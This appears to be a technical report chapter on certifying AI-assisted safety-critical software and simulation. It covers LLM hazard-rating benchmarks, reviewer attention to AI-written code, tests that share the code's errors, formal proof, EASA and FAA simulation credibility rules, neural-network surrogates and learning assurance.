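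*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this task, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test used 1,000 of 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all concerning one malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. When the models received three worked examples, they assigned QM to 14.9 per cent of the events that experts had rated ASIL A to C. The figure rose to 41.0 per cent when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The best score for ASIL classification was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common classes equally. A short set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

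The models were good at identifying who was at risk, but they often left out circumstances that affect the risk, such as a downhill road, and misjudged whether the driver could avoid the accident. Two engineers who independently reviewed the expert labels agreed on about 90 per cent of them, so disagreement among experts explains only a small part of the models' errors. Stronger models have appeared since and may have lower error rates. Wu and colleagues recommend using the models they tested to explore hazards and support documentation, and leaving the risk ratings to people.

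Repeated runs can expose unstable answers, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers applied an AI hazard-analysis tool to itself, and one hazard the tool listed was an engineer treating the findings of a single run as final when another run might give different ones.

### Whether reviewers stay attentive

A review protects against the model's errors only if the reviewer finds them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they missed 43 of the 71 defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of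 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Most participants had intermediate programming skills, and none was doing a formal safety review. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the hidden defects, so a trained avionics reviewer with a checklist would probably do better than the average participant. The misplaced confidence is still a problem, because a reviewer's signature records little more than the reviewer's confidence.

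A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, better models could make reviewers worse at catching defects, because they would see long runs of correct code between errors.

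Some evidence supports relying on reviewers. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, developers spent more time on code labelled as AI-written. However, those who trusted AI expected that code to have fewer logical errors and more quality or consistency problems, so the extra time may not go towards finding misread requirements. At AUMOVIO, nine developers tried the company's AI assistant for two weeks, and only one reported that its code always followed the rules. People who use such a tool every day may be more sceptical of it than participants in a short experiment.

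AI tools can also give reviewers more to check. In *Multi-Step Generation of Test Specifications using Large Language Models for System-Level Requirements* (2025), Milchevski, Frank and colleagues at Bosch found that an AI assistant reduced the effort of writing test specifications by 30 to 40 per cent. At 35 per cent, the same team could write about 1.5 times as many specifications. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each specification gets about a third less of their time.

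There is only weak evidence that firms could use AI reviewers to handle the extra review work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues, but did not find more of the serious ones or save time.

Better review procedures may help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. A reviewer could, for example, write down what a function should do in three awkward situations before opening the code. A firm can also plant known defects and count how many its reviewers find. If they find all 60 of 60, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about 5 per cent of defects of that kind. This is stronger evidence for a certifier than a reviewer's signature, provided that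 the planted defects resemble the model's real mistakes and the reviewers don't know when they are being tested.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Suppose a language model misreads one requirement in 100 when it writes code. If a separate tester also misreads one in 100, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same requirement only once in 10,000. In general,

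P(both wrong) = P(code wrong) × P(test wrong, given that the code is wrong).

If the tester repeats a misreading in the code half the time, errors go undetected in 0.01 × 0.5 of requirements, or one in 200. That is 50 times as many as if the two made mistakes independently, even though neither the code nor the tests look worse on their own.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a model's tests depend on its code. The study used faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, excluding those with the most obvious faults. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same session, detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with about 25 per cent for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step about the code did not eliminate this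 difference. Many tests triggered a fault but expected the wrong answer.

All five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or are now old. Current models write fewer faulty programs and better tests, so the two percentages don't describe today's tools well. The gap is likely to last longer, because it appeared in every model, with and without built-in reasoning. A firm can avoid this part of the problem with little effort by generating the tests in a separate session where the model can't see the code.

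The most extreme case of copying is a test that can never fail. Seres gives the example of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. A model writes a test for the function but gets the expected temperature by calling that same function. The test then compares the function with itself, so it passes even if the conversion is wrong.

Checking in a fresh session doesn't help if the model misreads the requirement the same way again. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect. Using models from two suppliers should make this less likely, but they were probably trained on much of the same public text, and an ambiguous requirement may mislead both. A separate human team can misread it too, but its members may know the vehicle and can ask the author what the requirement means.

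Tests can also be too coarse to reveal a misreading. Milchevski and colleagues give an example in which lane assist may activate only above 60 km/h. The test specification checks that the function is active at 65 km/h and inactive at 55, so a function with its threshold at 57 or 63 would pass. The Bosch assistant lets an engineer correct the test design before it writes the detailed steps, and that is a good time to add checks close to the limit. Its language model, Llama 3.1 70B, is well behind current ones, and a newer model might add those checks unprompted.

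### Full coverage of the wrong function

Structural coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during testing. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes the usual method: a tool adds monitoring instructions to the code and records which parts the tests exercise. Low coverage can expose weak tests or code that serves no requirement. But leaving out a required function does not lower coverage, because the measure counts only code that exists. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, average line coverage was between 95 and 99 per cent whether tests were written after the code or from the task description, but those written from the description found many more faults.

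DO-178C has another safeguard against missing functions. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that the developer must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to its verification. This makes a requirement with no code easy to spot. Traceability helps less when the code implements only part of a requirement, because the link exists and looks complete.

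A requirement for emergency braking might read, "The car shall brake automatically when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, unless the driver responds by pressing the accelerator." The engineers mean a new press of the pedal, because they want to let a driver who has noticed the danger accelerate out of it. If a language model interprets the exception as also covering a driver whose foot is already on the pedal, its code will brake only when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds and the pedal is released.

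A driver is looking at his phone at 90 km/h (25 m/s), with his foot still on the accelerator, as he approaches a stationary queue. When the time to collision reaches 1.5 seconds, the queue is 37.5 metres away. At a deceleration of 9 m/s², the car needs 25²/(2 × 9), or about 34.7 metres, to stop. If the brakes respond immediately, the correct function narrowly prevents the crash, but the AI-written function never brakes.

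The same model writes three tests:

- At 1.2 seconds with the pedal released, the car should brake.
- At 1.2 seconds with the pedal pressed, it should not brake.
- At 2 seconds with the pedal released, it should not brake.

All three tests pass. They also achieve full modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest structural measure in DO-178C, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. However, the code to detect a new press is missing, and the coverage report does not show this.

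| Check | Would it find the error? |
|---|---|
| Coding-rule checker | No, because the code breaks no rule |
| Tests from the same session | No, because one of them expects the car not to brake |
| Structural coverage | No, because the tests exercise all the existing code |
| Review against the requirement | Only if the reviewer asks where the pedal was before the danger arose |
| Tests by a separate team or model | Only if they include a pedal held down throughout |
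| Formal proof | Only if the specification refers to a change in pedal position |
| Simulation or track test with an inattentive driver | Yes, because the car fails to brake for the queue |

The last check works because its expected result, a car that stops in time, comes from the purpose of the function rather than the wording of the requirement. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) includes simulation, along with tests and static verification, in its process for AI-written adaptive cruise control. But a simulation covers only the situations somebody thinks of, and the inattentive driver should come from the hazard analysis. If a model also writes that analysis and leaves him out, the firm may never run the test that would reveal the error.

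Fixing the requirement would take less work. The engineers could write "unless the accelerator position increases by at least 20 percentage points after the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds". A separate tester would then have a good reason to include a case where the pedal doesn't move, and a reviewer could see that the code has no way to measure an increase.

### Formal proof and qualified checkers

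Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including those no tester would try. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), engineers write the specification, a language model writes the code within certain restrictions, and conventional tools try to prove the code correct. The whole process worked in all three of the study's cases. Such a proof largely removes the need to trust the model's programming and doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

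The firm has to trust the specification and the proof tool instead. If the specification for the braking function only requires braking when the pedal is released, the tool will correctly prove that the dangerous code satisfies it. The study acknowledges that certification would also require validated requirements, independence and tool qualification.

Qualifying a conventional proof tool under DO-330 is at least a familiar task. But *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the formal verification tool of that name, points out that frequent releases make qualification hard for an actively developed research tool. A firm may therefore prefer an older, stable version for certification work.

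A qualified checker covers only the properties it was designed to check, such as the absence of arithmetic overflow, so the team still needs reviewers to find misread requirements. A firm can use the checker to catch mechanical errors so that reviewers have more time to focus on what the code is supposed to do.

### How much of the work a model can take over

The argument for leaving the model unqualified is convincing when engineers write precise requirements, decide independently what results the tests should expect, and review all the AI-written code. It weakens with each of these jobs the firm also gives to a model. A firm that wants a model to write both code and tests should at least use a separate session for each and have an engineer set the expected results for safety-related tests. It should also keep people in charge of hazard ratings, because a rating that is too low reduces the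 checking of everything that follows.

Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging the prompts, the context, the model's identity and the analysers' reports, and requiring human approval before code moves to the next stage. A certifier could use such a log to tell whether the model had been given the code before it wrote the tests.

Human approval alone may not satisfy the authority. In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system's output too much or too little. The warning is about AI in aviation generally, but it applies well to code review. An applicant who relies on review should be able to show how long reviewers had for each function and how many planted defects they found.

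## What makes a simulation credible as certification evidence

Reviewers can read AI-written code, but they can't check a calculated panel strength just by inspecting it. Certifiers faced this problem long before neural networks, and they accept a simulated result if the applicant shows that the simulation is credible. A simulation is credible when verification, validation, known uncertainty and competent users justify trusting it for one stated use. An applicant who replaces the simulation with a surrogate model must justify trust in the surrogate equally well.

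### The European guidance is still a draft

An applicant can show that an aircraft structure is strong enough by tests alone or by analysis supported by tests. Most choose the second, because testing every critical condition would take too many specimens. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed certification memorandum (CM-S-014), sets out what the agency expects of this analysis for large aeroplanes when it uses finite-element simulation or similar methods.

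EASA published the proposed memorandum in July 2020 and took comments for three weeks. It was still not final in December 2025, when EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* showed the comments under review. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026), a set of slides by one of the agency's structures experts, lists the memorandum under future developments. Even a final memorandum would be non-binding. The draft is still a good guide to current practice, because EASA does not intend it to change methods the agency has long accepted. In it, EASA asks for more care when an applicant wants to rely more on simulation, test less or extrapolate further than before.

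The European aerospace standard prEN 9247 is meant for programmes that give simulation a larger role in qualification and certification. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations* (2025), lists the standard's publication date as 11 November 2026.

### Verifying the program and each calculation

EASA divides verification into two tasks. Code verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly and needs repeating only when the code changes. Calculation verification shows that a particular result is accurate, so the applicant has to do it for every analysis.

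One of the strictest code checks measures how quickly the error shrinks as the program divides the structure into smaller elements. Suppose the program's answer for a beam's deflection is wrong by 0.40 mm with a coarse mesh. With a second-order method, halving the size of the elements should reduce the error to about 0.10 mm, and halving it again to about 0.025 mm. If the error falls only to 0.20 mm and then 0.10 mm, the program probably contains a mistake, even though its answers are improving. Few realistic problems have a known exact answer, so developers can create a problem that has one. They choose a formula for the deflection, work out which load would produce it, and check the program's results for that load against the formula.

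EASA examines a solver's results but does not approve the solver itself. The supplier of a commercial package normally verifies the code and should provide the evidence on request. An applicant that writes its own program, or even a script that prepares data for a commercial package, has to verify that code itself.

In calculation verification, the engineer first checks the model's simplifications, such as leaving out small holes or treating a riveted joint as rigid, along with the material data, supports and loads. The engineer then estimates the numerical error, usually by refining the mesh until the answer stops changing much, and checks that the output is plausible.

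### Comparing the simulation with a test

Validation normally moves from small pieces to large ones. Engineers test and simulate many small material samples, then joints and stiffened panels, and finally perhaps a whole wing. If a prediction fails at one level, they can look for the cause before other effects obscure it. EASA wants analysts to make their predictions before they see the test results, so that nobody can adjust a model to fit them.

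Simulated deformations should commonly be within 5 per cent of measured values, and simulated stresses and strains within 10 per cent. EASA does not treat these figures as hard limits and may accept a larger difference in a non-critical condition. It expects applicants to show error bands for both the test and the analysis.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives a formula for using such error bands in its standard V&V 20, which it wrote for fluid flow and heat transfer. The comparison error is the simulated value *S* minus the measured value *D*:

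*E* = *S* − *D*

Part of *E* may come from something other than a fault in the model. The mesh may be too coarse, the specimen may be slightly thinner than its drawing, and the instruments may be inaccurate. If these errors are independent, the validation uncertainty is

*u*<sub>val</sub> = √(*u*<sub>num</sub>² + *u*<sub>input</sub>² + *u*<sub>D</sub>²),

where *u*<sub>num</sub> is the numerical uncertainty, *u*<sub>input</sub> the effect of uncertain inputs and *u*<sub>D</sub> the uncertainty of the test. The error of the model itself then probably lies within *E* ± *u*<sub>val</sub>, or within twice that distance for roughly 95 per cent confidence.

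Suppose a simulation predicts that a panel will fail at 515 kN, and in a test it fails at 500 kN. The numerical uncertainty, estimated by refining the mesh, is 4 kN. Varying the thickness and stiffness within their tolerances changes the prediction by about 12 kN, and the test has an uncertainty of 6 kN. Together, these give a validation uncertainty of √(16 + 144 + 36) = 14 kN. At roughly 95 per cent confidence, the model's error is therefore 15 ± 28 kN, or between −13 and +43 kN. The model could be overstating the strength by almost 9 per cent, even though its prediction was only 3 per cent above the test result.

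A poor test makes the result even less informative. If the test were uncertain by 40 kN, the validation uncertainty would rise to about 42 kN, and the same 15 kN difference would be compatible with a model error from −69 to +99 kN. EASA and the American authority, the FAA, disagree slightly on how closely a model must match a test. The FAA does not require a closer match than the test's own accuracy. EASA's draft accepts that reasoning only if the test data are of the highest possible quality, since otherwise an applicant could make validation easier by measuring badly.

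### Calibration is not validation

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its results agree better with a test. Suppose a simulated panel bends 12 per cent less than the real one. An engineer could soften the joints in the model until the two agree. But if the real panel bent more because its skin was thinner than in the model, the simulated joints are now too soft, and the model may give wrong predictions for the next panel, where the joints carry more of the load.

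A sounder method is to test a joint separately, measure its stiffness and enter that value in the model. EASA accepts calibration that adds physical knowledge in this way, but wants applicants to justify their approach. It warns against blind adjustment, which can produce unrealistic parameters and a model that is valid only for the test it was fitted to. Because a calibration test has already influenced the model, the engineer needs a different test to check whether the model can predict new results.

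### Staying within the validated range

A validated model is credible only for conditions similar to those in its tests. EASA's draft describes three situations. If the tests cover the most severe loads on a new aircraft, the applicant can use the model for the milder ones. If the applicant later increases the weight of an approved aircraft, some loads will lie outside the tested range, and a few more tests may be needed. If the applicant replaces metal with composite in a part that must withstand bird strikes, the old validation no longer applies. Small changes can also add up, so applicants should consider their combined effect.

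Under EASA's guidance on proof of structure, quoted in its *Additional information and links* (2026), applicants should compare the structure with previously tested ones and consider how accurate or conservative the method is. In practice, the applicant and the agency have to agree on how similar the structures must be. One way to make this less subjective, mentioned in the draft, is to require another test whenever the predicted strain exceeds, for example, 80 per cent of the allowable value.

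### People and records

EASA's draft calls modern simulation tools "deceivingly simple to use". An inexperienced analyst can easily produce a convincing picture of stresses from a bad model, so the applicant needs trained staff, peer review and written procedures.

In a Swedish study, laboratories tested steel beams in fire while analysts simulated the same standard test. Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov (2025), in *Certification by Analysis*, report that the simulated results varied more than the measured ones and were less conservative in about 13 per cent of cases. Everyone had followed the applicable rules, so a certifier could have accepted any of the results. Test laboratories need accreditation, but nothing equivalent exists for companies that provide simulations. The certifier also rarely receives the model, so the written report matters more.

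The report should identify the computer and the inputs, in addition to the details that EASA expects for any calculation tool. EASA expects applicants to keep their data as long as the design is in service, which may be decades. An applicant can store only the final model and its inputs if they are enough to reproduce the results, but may then also have to keep old software and computers.

### Aircraft seats: simulation in place of some crash tests

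Aircraft seats must pass crash tests with instrumented dummies. Since 2003, seat makers have replaced some physical tests with simulation under detailed published conditions, a practice called certification by analysis. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), advisory circular AC 20-146A, describes when a computer model can help with certification. The FAA issued the current revision in November 2024. EASA accepts the circular as a means of compliance, according to *EASA Aircraft Seat Certification Considerations* (2022), a guide by the training company Sassofia.

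An applicant can use a model to find the worst arrangement of a seat and then test that one physically. It can also use a model instead of a new test when it modifies a seat, but several conditions apply:

- The original seat must have passed its physical tests, and the applicant must validate the model against them. The FAA does not accept a model validated only against another validated model.
- The modified seat and its loading must resemble those in the tests. Results from a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one.
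- The modification must not use up too much spare strength. A part that could originally carry at least twice its load must still be able to carry at least 1.5 times its load.
- Significant changes to the material of the floor attachments, or to how they transfer load, require new tests.
- The applicant must use the same software version and type of computer as in the validation, or validate the model again.

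The simulation should agree with the test to within 10 per cent on the peak loads in the belts and at the floor, the load on the dummy's spine and the deformation of critical parts. The head injury criterion (HIC), a score calculated from the head's acceleration, should agree to within 100 units. The applicant and the FAA can agree on other tolerances, but only before the work begins.

The FAA also recommends leaving a margin below the legal limits. The load on the spine must not exceed 1,500 lb, or about 6.7 kN. Repeated tests of the same cushion vary by about ±125 lb, which the FAA converts into a standard deviation of 42 lb. For 95 per cent confidence of meeting the limit, a result should be no higher than 1,500 − 1.645 × 42, or about 1,430 lb. The same reasoning gives a recommended maximum of 890 for HIC, compared with the legal limit of 1,000.

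This margin covers variation between tests but not the model's own error. For the Hybrid II dummy, the applicant also has to subtract any underprediction found in the validation. If the test measured 1,400 lb and the model predicted 1,350 lb, the limit for the model drops from 1,430 lb to 1,380 lb. There is no such deduction for the FAA Hybrid III dummy. In theory, a model of that dummy could underpredict by the permitted 10 per cent and give 1,430 lb for a seat whose real load is almost 1,600 lb.

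The FAA warns that validating a model only with tests where nothing broke gives little confidence that the model can predict a failure. The same problem affects a surrogate model trained mostly on panels that stay well within their limits.

### Matching the evidence to the use

A simulation that helps to plan a test needs less supporting evidence than one that replaces it. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction for helicopters by grading a simulation's influence at four levels: reducing the risk of flight tests, choosing the critical points to fly, replacing some of the tests, and replacing all of them for a given requirement. It also grades the simulation's predictability, from conditions entirely between test points to conditions entirely beyond them.

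One example from Padfield and colleagues is the rule that a helicopter must remain controllable near the ground in winds of 17 knots from any direction. Finding the limit in flight is dangerous, so simulation could be safer as well as cheaper. But the applicant would have to model how air from the main rotor interacts with the ground and the tail rotor, which is difficult. Padfield and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before simulation alone can earn full credit for every requirement.

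They measure credibility with a confidence ratio, which is the margin between predicted and required performance divided by the uncertainty of the prediction. The panel from the first section had a predicted strength of 108 per cent of the required load, a margin of 8 percentage points. If the prediction is uncertain by 10 points, the ratio is 0.8, and the panel may be too weak. If better evidence reduces the uncertainty to 4 points, the ratio rises to 2. They recommend setting a minimum acceptable ratio, so a design with a small margin would need a more accurate model.

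Under the UK Military Aviation Authority's rule RA 5812, *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*, a simulation's level also depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. In the rule's worked example, where a wrong decision could be catastrophic, a simulation with negligible influence on the decision is at Level C, one with moderate influence is at Level B, and one with significant influence is at Level A. At Level B, the developer must meet every requirement of the chosen standard. Level A also requires a safety argument that deals with the consequences of failure.

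RA 5812 advises against building a model for a minor purpose and later using it for a more important one, because the developer may have to reconstruct evidence that nobody collected at the time. Engineers could easily make this mistake with a neural network that proves useful for sketching panels. If they might later want to include its predictions in a compliance report, they should record its training data and test results from the beginning.

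More guidance on simulation is appearing, but not all of it covers structures. EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026) allows piloted simulation to replace some or all flight tests of how vertical take-off aircraft handle. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) explicitly excludes structural design. Car regulators have their own rules for virtual tests.

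### When a neural network replaces the solver

EASA wrote CM-S-014 for equation-based methods but notes that many of its considerations apply to other kinds of analysis. Garcia's slides list surrogate models as a separate future development and refer to EASA's work on AI, including a study of a surrogate for an electric aircraft. The FAA's seat circular defines computer modelling as finite-element or multi-body analysis. Applicants may use other methods, but an applicant with a neural network would have to make a separate case.

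Verification is the hardest part to carry over to neural networks. Developers can check that the software runs the network correctly, but this only confirms the arithmetic. Since the network does not solve equations, there is no exact solution to compare it with. More training data usually reduces the error, but not at a known rate, so developers cannot detect a fault by checking that rate, as they could with the beam program.

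An engineer could instead treat the network as an approximate way of solving the solver's equations and count its error relative to the solver as numerical uncertainty in the ASME formula. This is reasonable in principle, but the network's error is harder to estimate for a particular panel. The engineer can estimate the solver's numerical error by refining the mesh, but can find the network's error only by running the solver, which removes the reason for having the network. For panels that nobody simulates, the engineer has to rely on a statistical bound.

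Training is also a form of calibration, in which the developer adjusts thousands or millions of parameters until the network's output agrees with the solver's. An engineer may notice an unrealistic joint stiffness in a finite-element model, but a network's parameters have no physical meaning, so there are no realistic values to compare them with. Developers therefore keep some solver runs out of the training data and use them to check the trained network. This is a fair check of how well the network matches the solver, but it isn't validation, because the solver's results are predictions too.

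Even a comparison with physical tests can mislead. Suppose a company calibrates its solver on 12 panel tests, trains a network on the solver's results, and then compares the network with the same 12 tests. Good agreement is almost guaranteed. The company needs to compare the network with tests it didn't use for calibration or training.

RA 5812 gives surrogates as an example of where Level A might demand extra evidence. The developer could show that the original model can be reconstructed from the simplified one with reasonable accuracy. That suits methods that compress a simulation into a few basic patterns, which an engineer can recombine. If a network returns only a failure load, however, nobody can recover the stresses and deformations from its output.

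### The two errors of a surrogate

The invented figures below show how a surrogate's error relative to the solver can combine with the solver's error relative to the real panel. All four panels actually fail at 500 kN.

| Panel | Solver (kN) | Surrogate (kN) | Surrogate error | Solver error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design | 510 | 512 | +2 | +10 | +12 |
| Ribs peel off the skin, which the solver leaves out | 545 | 548 | +3 | +45 | +48 |
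| Unlike the training data | 505 | 560 | +55 | +5 | +60 |
| Errors cancel | 470 | 498 | +28 | −30 | −2 |

If the required load is 520 kN, the surrogate predicts a margin of about 5 per cent for the panel with peeling ribs, but the panel is actually about 4 per cent too weak. The surrogate matches the solver to within 3 kN, and would match it just as closely on 10,000 similar panels, because it has learned to reproduce the solver's error. Only a physical test can reveal the type of failure missing from the solver.

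On the panel where the two errors cancel, the surrogate looks almost perfect in a physical test, but on a slightly different panel the errors may add up. The company therefore can't rely on physical tests alone and has to measure each error separately.

If the surrogate adds an uncertainty of 1 per cent and the solver an independent uncertainty of 6 per cent, the total is √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1 per cent. Making the surrogate ten times more accurate reduces the total only to 6.0 per cent, while halving the solver's uncertainty reduces it to 3.2 per cent. In this case, a few more panel tests would do more for credibility than thousands of additional solver runs.

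A small average error can also be misleading if engineers use the surrogate to search for the best design. If 10,000 designs are equally strong and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the design with the highest predicted strength will, on average, be nearly 4 per cent weaker than predicted. This happens because the search tends to select designs whose strength the surrogate overestimates. Running the solver on the selected design removes this bias, but the solver's own error remains.

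### Is a surrogate only interpolation?

Defenders of surrogates can reply that engineers have always read buckling factors from charts and interpolated aerodynamic forces from tables. Padfield and colleagues expect piloted simulators to use detailed airflow calculations in simplified form, such as data maps. On this view, a neural network is a more convenient table, and the existing rules cover it.

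The comparison is fair when the inputs are few, the data are dense and the behaviour is smooth. The buckling load of a flat plate, for instance, grows with the cube of its thickness. If a table has values for 2.0 and 2.2 mm, the average of the two is about 0.7 per cent too high for a plate of 2.1 mm. With entries every 0.1 mm, the largest error in this range falls to about 0.2 per cent. An engineer can calculate in advance how many entries will keep such errors acceptable.

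Running the solver for every combination of input values becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten values for each input, 3 inputs require 1,000 runs and 10 inputs require 10 billion. A training set of 50,000 panels with 20 inputs therefore covers only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Most new designs are also close to the edge of the data for at least one input. If each input varies evenly and independently over its range, only about 12 per cent of designs have all 20 inputs within the middle 90 per cent of their ranges. Padfield and colleagues note that a small extrapolation might deserve as much confidence as a large interpolation, so being inside the range of the data is not enough to make a prediction credible.

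Neural networks often predict well even with many inputs, because a panel's strength may depend mainly on a few combinations of them. They can be wrong where the panel's behaviour changes and there are few training data. For example, taller ribs make a panel stronger until the ribs themselves begin to buckle. If the training set contains few tall, thin ribs, the network may predict that strength keeps rising with rib height when it actually falls.

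A solver has an advantage over a trained network when the shape is new, because its equations still apply, provided that the model includes the relevant physics. Santandrea and colleagues describe how the Swedish institute RISE certifies scaffolding. RISE tests a section 8 metres high and accepts the model if its failure load and deformations agree with the test to within 10 per cent, then uses the model to calculate the strength of a section 24 metres high. There would be no comparable reason to trust a prediction for a taller scaffold from a network trained only on 8-metre ones.

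An applicant can strengthen the interpolation argument by narrowing the network's domain of use, for example to one material, one rib shape and four variable dimensions. Covering every combination of ten values for each dimension would take 10,000 solver runs. At ten minutes per run, 100 computers could finish them in less than a day. The applicant could then add runs wherever the type of failure changes, run physical tests across the same range and make the software reject any panel outside it.

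## How EASA asks for representative data and a controlled learning process

A neural network's predictions of panel strength depend on the solver runs used to train it, so a certifier has to judge the data and the training as well as the finished network. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned and recorded activities that give confidence in such a model. It developed the idea mainly for AI on board aircraft, but an applicant whose engineering tool uses machine learning has little other guidance.

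### What makes a data set good enough

Representativeness is how well a data set reflects the conditions in which engineers will use the model. People easily confuse it with completeness, volume, diversity and label accuracy (whether the answers recorded for the examples are correct).

| Property | Question | Panel data that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Do conditions appear in about the same proportions as in use? | Half the panels are from cargo floors, but the tool will mostly assess fuselage panels |
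| Completeness | Do the data cover the whole domain of use? | The domain starts at a skin thickness of 1.2 mm, but the thinnest panel has 1.6 mm |
| Volume | Are there enough examples? | 200 panels for a network with 20 inputs |
| Diversity | Do the examples differ enough from one another? | 50,000 panels are slight variations on 40 designs |
| Label accuracy | Are the recorded answers right? | The solver leaves out a type of failure |

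A large data set can still be incomplete. Suppose a team divides each of six panel dimensions into five bands, which gives 15,625 combinations. If it picks 50,000 panels at random, each combination gets 3.2 panels on average, but more than 600 combinations, about 4 per cent, get none.

As the previous section showed, no data set can cover every combination of values across 20 dimensions. It would be practical for the team to check every pair of dimensions instead, which leaves only 4,750 combinations. But this would miss a gap that involves three dimensions, such as having no examples of thin skin with tall, widely spaced ribs.

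Coverage checks also don't test whether the labels are correct. In the previous section's example, the solver did not model ribs peeling off the skin. The label of every affected panel would therefore be wrong, and further runs would repeat the error.

### Ordinary flights contain almost no extreme loads

A data set can match real flying perfectly and still lack the loads needed to judge strength. Aircraft structures must withstand limit load, the highest load expected in service, and carry ultimate load, usually 1.5 times as much, without failing. Suppose a company trains a network on 10,000 randomly chosen airline flights to predict the load on a wing, and a gust that brings the wing close to limit load occurs once in 50,000 flights. The chance that the data contain no such gust is 82 per cent. The data should contain no ultimate loads, because the aircraft is designed never to meet one.

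The average error barely reflects the network's large error in the severe gust. If the network is wrong by 1 per cent on ordinary flights and by 30 per cent in the gust, its average error over all flights is about 1.0006 per cent.

The company can add severe cases from simulation, but the data then no longer match ordinary flying. A set of slides published by EASA (2024) calls the balance between representativeness and diversity delicate. One way to handle it is to measure the error separately for each condition. If *p* is a condition's share of real flights and *e* is the network's average error in that condition, the average error in service is

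*E* = *p*<sub>ordinary</sub> × *e*<sub>ordinary</sub> + *p*<sub>severe</sub> × *e*<sub>severe</sub>.

With 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 severe test cases, the plain average would be 15.5 per cent, and the formula corrects it to 1.0006 per cent. The right figure depends on the use. Fatigue damage builds up over thousands of flights, so a fatigue engineer needs conditions in the proportions that occur in service. An engineer checking static strength needs the 30 per cent figure for severe cases, because one severe gust can break the wing. For that engineer, a representative data set resembles the critical load cases rather than the typical flight.

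In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. An applicant could answer by agreeing on a minimum number of examples for each. Most of the severe examples will be simulated, because severe gusts can't be produced on demand. The labels may therefore be least reliable where the margin of safety is smallest, so physical tests are most useful there.

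### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, added a second dip for data and training, which turned the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, which a team could apply to the panel network as follows.

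The team starts with requirements, as in any system development. It might require that the network never overstate strength by more than 5 per cent, for aluminium panels with one rib shape and skins between 1.2 and 4 mm thick. EASA calls such a range the operational design domain. Werner considers it a key part of the developer's argument because it is the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data.

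In data management, the team runs the solver, labels the panels with the results and divides them into training, validation and test sets. It uses the training set to adjust the network's parameters, the validation set to compare candidate networks, and the test set to assess the chosen network. Comparing networks on the validation set is unrelated to validating a simulation, which means checking it against the real world.

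Before training, the team plans the learning process. It decides which networks to try, how to measure their errors and how to choose among them, and it sets up the computers and software. It then trains the candidates, compares them on the validation set and repeats these steps until it selects one.

In the first round of verification, the team uses the test set to measure how well the network generalises, meaning how it performs on panels it was not trained on. The team passes any failures to the safety assessment. The objectives in EASA's 2024 slides also include stability and robustness. For instance, a 0.01 mm change in skin thickness should not make the predicted strength jump, and a slightly different training set should not produce a very different network.

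Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantees about generalisation. Suppose 20 candidate networks each overstate the strength of 2 per cent of panels by more than the permitted amount. On a test set of 1,000 panels, the best of the 20 will typically show a rate of about 1.2 per cent through luck alone. A team that picks that network and reports its score will make it look much safer than it is.

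Next, the team implements the model on the machine where it will run. On an aircraft, this can mean special hardware and a compressed version of the network. In a design office, the team may only have to add the network to the program engineers use to size panels, but that program could still pass the thickness in inches to a network trained on millimetres.

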